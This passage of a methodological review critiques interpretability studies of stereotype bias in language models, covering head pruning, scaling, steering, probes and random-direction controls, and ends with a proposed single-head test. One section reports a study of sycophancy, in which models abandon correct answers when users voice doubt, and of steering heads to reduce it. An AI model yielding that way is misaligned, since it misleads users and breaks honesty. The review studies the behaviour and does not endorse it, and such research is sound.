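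The test is partly circular, because the ranking came from the gradient of the same SEAT score. It mainly confirms that the gradient predicts what happens when the heads go completely. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, which compares how likely BERT finds "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is emotional", after correcting for how likely each pronoun is when the adjective is also missing. They applied it to three pairs of topics:

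| Top-ranked heads switched off | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Across all settings, from 10 heads removed to 45, bias was lower than in the intact model in 20 of 24 measurements. But bias doesn't fall steadily as more heads are removed, and for career and family it hardly changes at first, then ends up higher than at the start. The smallest setting removes 10 heads, so we don't know how removing only the three best-performing heads would affect this measure. There is also no comparison with removing random heads, which matters because a damaged model may give "she" and "he" more similar probabilities simply because all its predictions have become vaguer.

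### Choosing how many heads to remove

Ma and colleagues tested whether the heads that help a classifier detect stereotypes also make a model prefer them. They removed heads one at a time, starting from the top of their Shapley ranking, and calculated the StereoSet scores at each step. In all six models, the combined score at some point exceeded the intact model's. The largest gain they describe was in T5-base, where removing 62 heads raised the combined score by 3.09 points, brought the stereotype score within 0.11 of the ideal 50, and improved the language modelling score.

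They chose to remove 62 heads because the combined score was best there, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new data. If removing heads had no real effect and the score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 144 independent values would be about 2.6 points above the average. Neighbouring steps share most of their removed heads, so the values aren't independent and the real figure would be lower, but random variation could still account for much of a 3-point gain. The choice of how many heads to remove matters for Flan-T5-base, where removing 11 gave the best combined score without harming the model's language ability, but removing 131 gave a higher one because the stereotype score fell by enough to outweigh the damage.

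In an experiment that comes close to a control, Ma and colleagues removed heads from BERT using the ranking for RoBERTa, and the reverse. The two models have the same layout, but separate training gave their heads different functions, so a head in one has no particular connection to the head in the same position in the other. The combined score still rose above that of the intact model, with 29 heads removed from BERT and 37 from RoBERTa. They suggest that stereotype heads may sit in similar layers in both models. It is also possible that almost any order of removal reaches a better score at some point. We could test which explanation is right by comparing these results with 100 random orders, each judged at its own best point.

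Removing the heads also hurt performance on harder language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 61.4% in BERT and from 72.6% to 67.2% in RoBERTa. Scores on most of the other tasks changed by less.

### A probe that collapses while the output stays the same

Zeroing the entries that D'Souza's probe depended on (about 400 in GPT-2 Small) barely changed the models' stereotype scores. The score fell by 0.12 points in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 points in Llama 3.2 1B, equivalent to roughly 5 and 23 of StereoSet's 4,229 items.

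D'Souza illustrates the redundancy explanation with a toy example in which the stereotype signal along one direction in the residual stream has a strength of 1.0. Removing the selected entries lowers it to 0.5, which is still enough to affect the output. The explanation is plausible, but D'Souza didn't test it. A direct test would be to remove the direction from the whole residual stream at every layer and see whether the stereotype score falls.

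GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right, which suggests another explanation. "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and "The Hispanic is usually clean" are identical until the last word, so the head outputs before that word are too. The probe can tell the sentences apart only from outputs at "dirty" or "clean". But the model calculates the probability of "dirty" one token earlier, at "usually". Entries that respond to the trait word come too late to affect that probability, so zeroing them could leave the stereotype score unchanged even without redundancy.

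D'Souza also looked for single entries that were much more active for stereotypical words than for the alternatives, and zeroed the 100 most extreme entries from the attention heads, one at a time. Zeroing an entry changed the log-likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.01% on average and 0.25% at most. In 42% of cases, the stereotypical word became more likely.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* found similarly mixed effects with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into thousands of candidate concepts. The study selected features that responded differently to stereotypical and other answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured bias on a separate set of stereotypes. Across four collections of features from three models, switching off a feature reduced bias in 43.4% to 62.5% of cases, depending on the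 collection.

The share of statistically significant reductions was 9.6% in the best collection and 1.8 to 4.3% in the others. If the tests were two-sided at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 2.5%. These features come from the residual stream, but a head that is more active for stereotypes may likewise promote them, counteract them or do neither, and we have to intervene to find out which.

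### Scaling heads down and then fine-tuning

In *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025) scaled heads down instead of switching them off, which they called soft pruning. They looked for heads whose strongest attention weight rose and fell with a measure of how much the context changed the model's answer. They then multiplied the matrices that produce these heads' queries, keys and values by $1 - \alpha_h$, where $\alpha_h$ is between 0 and 1.

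Scaling all three matrices changes both where a head attends and how much it passes on. With $\alpha_h = 0.5$, queries and keys both halve, so the match between them falls to a quarter. In the "The nurse smiled" example from the start of this report, the attention weights would change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, while every value vector halved. The head would attend more to "nurse" but pass on less from it. The method is also described inconsistently. According to the text, the most strongly correlated heads are reduced most, but the published table gives them an $\alpha_h$ of 0.3 to 0.5 and weakly correlated heads 0.7 to 0.9. With those values, the formula would shrink the weakly correlated heads most.

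After the scaling, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 unbiased examples. A drop in bias at the end of the process could therefore come from the extra training. They do report each step separately, and for LLaMA 3.2-3B the scores were:

| | BBQ bias | StereoSet bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Head scaling only | 0.48 | 0.53 |
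| Both | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Head scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning, and combining them did best. However, the bias score is the share of answers that differ from the correct, unbiased one. BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups, offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would score 0.67. The original LLaMA 3.2-3B scored 0.68. Its improvement may therefore reflect better question answering as well as weaker stereotypes. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also rose from 0.51 to 0.57 with head scaling alone.

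Hossain and colleagues also scaled heads individually, including some that they hadn't linked to bias. Turning down head 0 by 90% raised the BBQ score of LLaMA 3.2-3B from 0.68 to 0.70 and lowered its MMLU score from 0.51 to 0.44, so weakening a head doesn't always reduce the measured bias. But they combined the behaviour of heads across layers, much as Leteno and colleagues did, so we can't tell from their results which layer's head 0 was responsible.

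### Why steering can work along an unused direction

Steering avoids the problem of redundancy, because a strong enough intervention can change the output even when other heads carry the same information. But it can also work when the model doesn't use the head's own signal. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, point out that every component adds vectors to the residual stream, so later layers process an injected vector just as they would the output of another component. The injected vector therefore affects those layers even if no head normally produces anything like it.

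An intervention on a head can have a large effect along a direction that barely affects the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 0.01 for nurses and −0.01 for bankers. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly. If each unit of this entry raises the log-odds of the word "friendly" by 0.5, the natural difference of 0.02 changes the log-odds by only 0.01, and ablating the entry would have no noticeable effect. But if a researcher adds 6 to the entry, the log-odds rise by 3, which makes the odds of "friendly" about 20 times as high.

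Pushes of this size are common. Tallini and colleagues took a push that normally covers every layer of Mistral-7B and concentrated it in 42 of the model's 1,024 heads, making it about 15 times stronger to keep its total size the same. This cut a measure of toxicity from 0.237 to 0.003, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 13.0, so the model's text also became less natural.

Their results also suggest that probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to where steering will work. They chose heads whose outputs resembled the vectors for relevant words, and compared this with inference-time intervention, which picks heads by probe accuracy. In a test on deepseek-7b that aimed to lower toxicity, their method reduced it from 0.241 to 0.026, while the probe-based method raised it to 0.332. The probe-based method did work on another task, making film reviews more negative, where it cut the share of positive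 text from 0.658 to 0.202. The two methods also calculate their steering vectors differently, so the choice of heads may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

### SCoUT's steering experiment

Wu and colleagues tested their warmth and competence heads by steering. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the output of each selected head at every step:

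$$x' = x + \alpha\, w$$

A positive α should make the text warmer (or more competent), and a negative α should do the reverse. The first test used a few stories, including one in which a CEO meets a stranger in the street. The CEO was guarded and cautious at α = −50, and friendly and helpful at α = +50. In another story, an intern gives a research talk, and steering the competence heads changed the intern from hesitant to confident.

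For a numerical test, the model wrote reviews of professors of different races and genders. Wan and Chang's earlier classifier scored the sentences for communality, meaning describing someone as caring, helpful and concerned with others. Wu and colleagues use communality as a stand-in for warmth.

| Professor | α = −30 | No steering | α = +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 36.43 | 61.25 | 90.83 |
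| White woman | 42.36 | 62.29 | 91.88 |
| Black man | 43.33 | 63.33 | 76.77 |
| Black woman | 39.38 | 58.45 | 83.81 |
| Hispanic man | 57.02 | 49.38 | 86.43 |
| Hispanic woman | 30.89 | 56.31 | 81.76 |
| Asian man | 34.20 | 61.04 | 91.77 |
| Asian woman | 41.88 | 52.29 | 88.42 |

Wu and colleagues report average shifts of −17.10 and +29.17 points. (The plain averages of the eight rows are −17.36 and +28.42, perhaps because some groups had more sentences than others.) The exception is the Hispanic man, whose reviews became 7.65 points more communal when steering should have made them less so. His reviews had the lowest score without steering. That score may have been low by chance, which would explain part of the rise, but if it had fallen about as much as the others, it would have ended around 30, not 57.

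The paper gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 1.5 and 3.8 for the two shifts. We can reproduce these from the table by dividing each average shift by the standard deviation of its eight values, so each observation is a group average rather than an individual review. With eight observations, these effect sizes correspond to t-statistics of about 4.3 and 10.8, so the shifts are very unlikely to be noise in the reviews.

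### Are the heads more than correlational artifacts?

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that the heads are "not merely correlational artifacts". They are right in one sense, because adding the probe's direction to these heads changed what the model wrote, and did so as intended in 15 of 16 comparisons. This wouldn't have happened if the direction had no connection to the output.

The stronger claim, that the model normally uses these heads to apply stereotypes, doesn't follow. The paper reports no comparison with random heads or random directions, so we can't tell whether the 20 best warmth heads are better places to push than any other 20. It also doesn't compare the push with the natural variation in the heads. A push of $\alpha w$ moves the head's output by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The probes' predictions for the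 warmest and coldest ten groups differ by only 0.087 on average, which corresponds to a distance of $0.087 / \lVert w \rVert$ along the same direction. The push is therefore larger than the natural gap by a factor of

$$\frac{30\,\lVert w \rVert^2}{0.087}$$

If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.4, and the steering would exaggerate something the head does. If $\lVert w \rVert$ is 1, the factor is about 345, and the steering would be far outside anything that the name of a group could produce, as in the toy example above. These figures assume that the probes work on unscaled head outputs, and averaging over the prompt may have made the natural gap look smaller than it is.

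The measure is also a poor match for the claim. Steering made the reviews of nearly every group warmer or colder together, which shows control over tone, but a stereotype is a difference between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 14 points without steering, 15 with positive steering and 26 with negative steering, so neither direction narrowed it. The unsteered reviews also don't show the familiar stereotype of women as more communal, since the men averaged 58.8 and the women 57.3.

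The communality score may not separate warmth from general approval. Steering that made all the reviews more favourable could raise the score by adding praise of every kind, including praise for helpfulness. Wu and colleagues could check this by scoring the same reviews for competence. If the warmth heads carry warmth specifically, steering them should change communality much more than it changes descriptions of ability. The paper reports no numerical test of the competence heads.

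### Comparing with random directions and random heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies another behaviour and shows how much a control can change the interpretation of steering. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues measured how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user expresses doubt. They fitted a probe to each head, picked the heads with the most accurate probes, and pushed each head's output away from its probe's direction. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they first scaled the direction to length 1 and then multiplied it by a measure of spread, so the size of the push didn't depend on the length of $w$.

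They also added random directions, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the probe's weights. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Random direction in attention | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in attention | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction in feed-forward layers | 42.6 | 44.7 |
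| Probe direction in feed-forward layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Llama, the probe's direction reduced the rate by 26.7 points, but a random direction reduced it by 9.0, so only 17.7 points are specific to the probe. Without the random control, we would have attributed all 26.7 to it. The need for this control is even clearer in Llama's feed-forward layers, where steering with the probe's direction seemed useful but a random direction did just as well.

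The results also show that detecting a behaviour from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that steering those activations will change it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream detected this behaviour with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering the residual stream barely changed how often the behaviour occurred.

The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, of which the models first answered between 82 and 90 correctly. If those counts are right, the difference between the probe and random directions is about 2.5 standard errors in Llama and 1.4 in Gemma, assuming the runs are independent. This is fairly good evidence for Llama but weak evidence for Gemma. Genadi and colleagues also tuned the number of heads and the strength of the push, which could favour the probe if they didn't do the same for the random directions.

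This control tests whether the direction matters, but not whether the choice of heads does. To test that for SCoUT, a researcher would draw 20 heads at random from the same layers as the best 20 and push each one by the same length along the warmth probe already fitted to it. Repeating this with 100 random sets would show how often other heads do as well. If a typical random set also raised communality by 29 points, the heads with the best probe scores would be no better for steering warmth than most others in those layers.

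### Reading and influence peak in different layers

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compares decodability and influence directly, but in whole layers instead of heads. For each of three models, the study identified the layer where a stereotype probe did best and the layer with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. The probe did best around the middle of each model (layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example), while estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three. The two layers were separated by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma-2-9B and 36% in Qwen3-8B.

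The study estimated each layer's influence on the answer with attribution patching, a fast approximation to copying activations from one run into another. The method uses two versions of a question, such as one with evidence about who struggled with a phone and one without. For each layer, it multiplies the difference in activations between the two versions by the gradient of the answer's score. The result approximates how much the score would change if the layer's activations came from the other version.

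We should partly expect a late peak from this method. If a researcher replaces the residual stream at every token, the later layers compute exactly what they did in the other run, so the true effect is the same at every layer. Any differences between layers would come from the approximation, which is most accurate near the end. If the researcher replaces it only at the last token, the effect will grow with depth, because information has to reach that token before it can affect the answer. The paper doesn't specify which tokens were replaced.

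Despite the gap, the middle layers have some influence on the output. This influence was detectable from layer 11 in Llama, before the probe reached its peak, and from layer 17 in the other two models. But the gap does suggest that the layers where a probe reads a stereotype best may not be the best layers for changing it. SCoUT steers the heads that a probe reads best, so it may be missing more effective ones in later layers.

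Another problem is that the probe could succeed without any information about stereotypes. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather try to book a taxi by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. For the probe, the study attached either the correct answer, the grandson, or the stereotyped one, the grandfather. The stereotyped answer is wrong in every pair, so the probe could be detecting only that an answer contradicts the text.

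The study's controls don't rule out the possibility that the probes detect wrong answers rather than stereotypes. Probes with shuffled labels performed at chance, but they would do so in either case. A better control would add stories in which the grandfather is the one who struggles, so that the stereotyped answer is correct. If the probe still labels "grandfather" as the stereotyped answer, it is detecting a stereotype. If it switches to "grandson", it is detecting wrong answers, and the 36 to 53% gap reflects how models process them.

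### A test for one head

A convincing test would use half of the groups to choose one head, its probe and all the settings, and then use only the other half for the test itself. The prompts would name a group without describing it, as in "My neighbour is a nurse and seems very". The researcher would record the log-odds of "friendly" against "unfriendly" as the next word for each group, then calculate how steeply these log-odds rise with people's warmth ratings of the groups. This slope, say 0.40, measures the stereotype in the model's output.

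The next step removes the warmth information from the head and leaves the rest of its output alone. If $z_g$ is the head's output for group $g$ and $\bar{z}$ is its average over the groups, the researcher replaces $z_g$ with

$$z_g' = z_g - \frac{w \cdot (z_g - \bar{z})}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe then makes the same prediction for every group. If the slope falls to 0.30, a quarter of the effect depends on this head.

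If the slope stays at 0.40, other heads may be compensating for the changed one. To test this, the researcher would make the same change in every head from which a probe can decode warmth, then restore only the chosen head. If the slope falls to 0.10 when all the heads are changed and rises to 0.25 when the chosen head is restored, that head can supply half of the heads' combined effect, even though changing it alone left the slope the same.

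The researcher would steer the head only within the range of values that real groups produce. For a sentence about nurses, the researcher would set the head's position along $w$ to its value for bankers, and do the reverse for a sentence about bankers. If the model uses the head, "friendly" should become less likely for nurses and more likely for bankers. Steering beyond that range may also change the output, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model normally uses the head.

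| Remove from this head | Restore to this head alone | Swap between groups | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope falls | Slope recovers | Output shifts | The model uses the head, and others don't fully replace it |
| No change | Slope recovers | Little or no shift | The head carries a usable copy of what other heads also supply |
| No change | No recovery | No shift, except with a much larger push | The direction can affect the output, but the head doesn't normally use it to do so |
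| No change | No recovery | No shift at any strength | Warmth is decodable from the head, but the test found no sign of use |

The researcher needs to compare each change with two sets of 99 changes of the same size, one along random directions in the same head and one along the warmth probes of other heads in nearby layers. If the original change has a larger effect than all 99 in a set, the p-value for that comparison is 1/100. The researcher would also record the log-odds of "clever" against "stupid" in the same prompts. If removing warmth from the head flattened the slope for competence just as much, the head would be contributing general approval of the group rather than warmth specifically.
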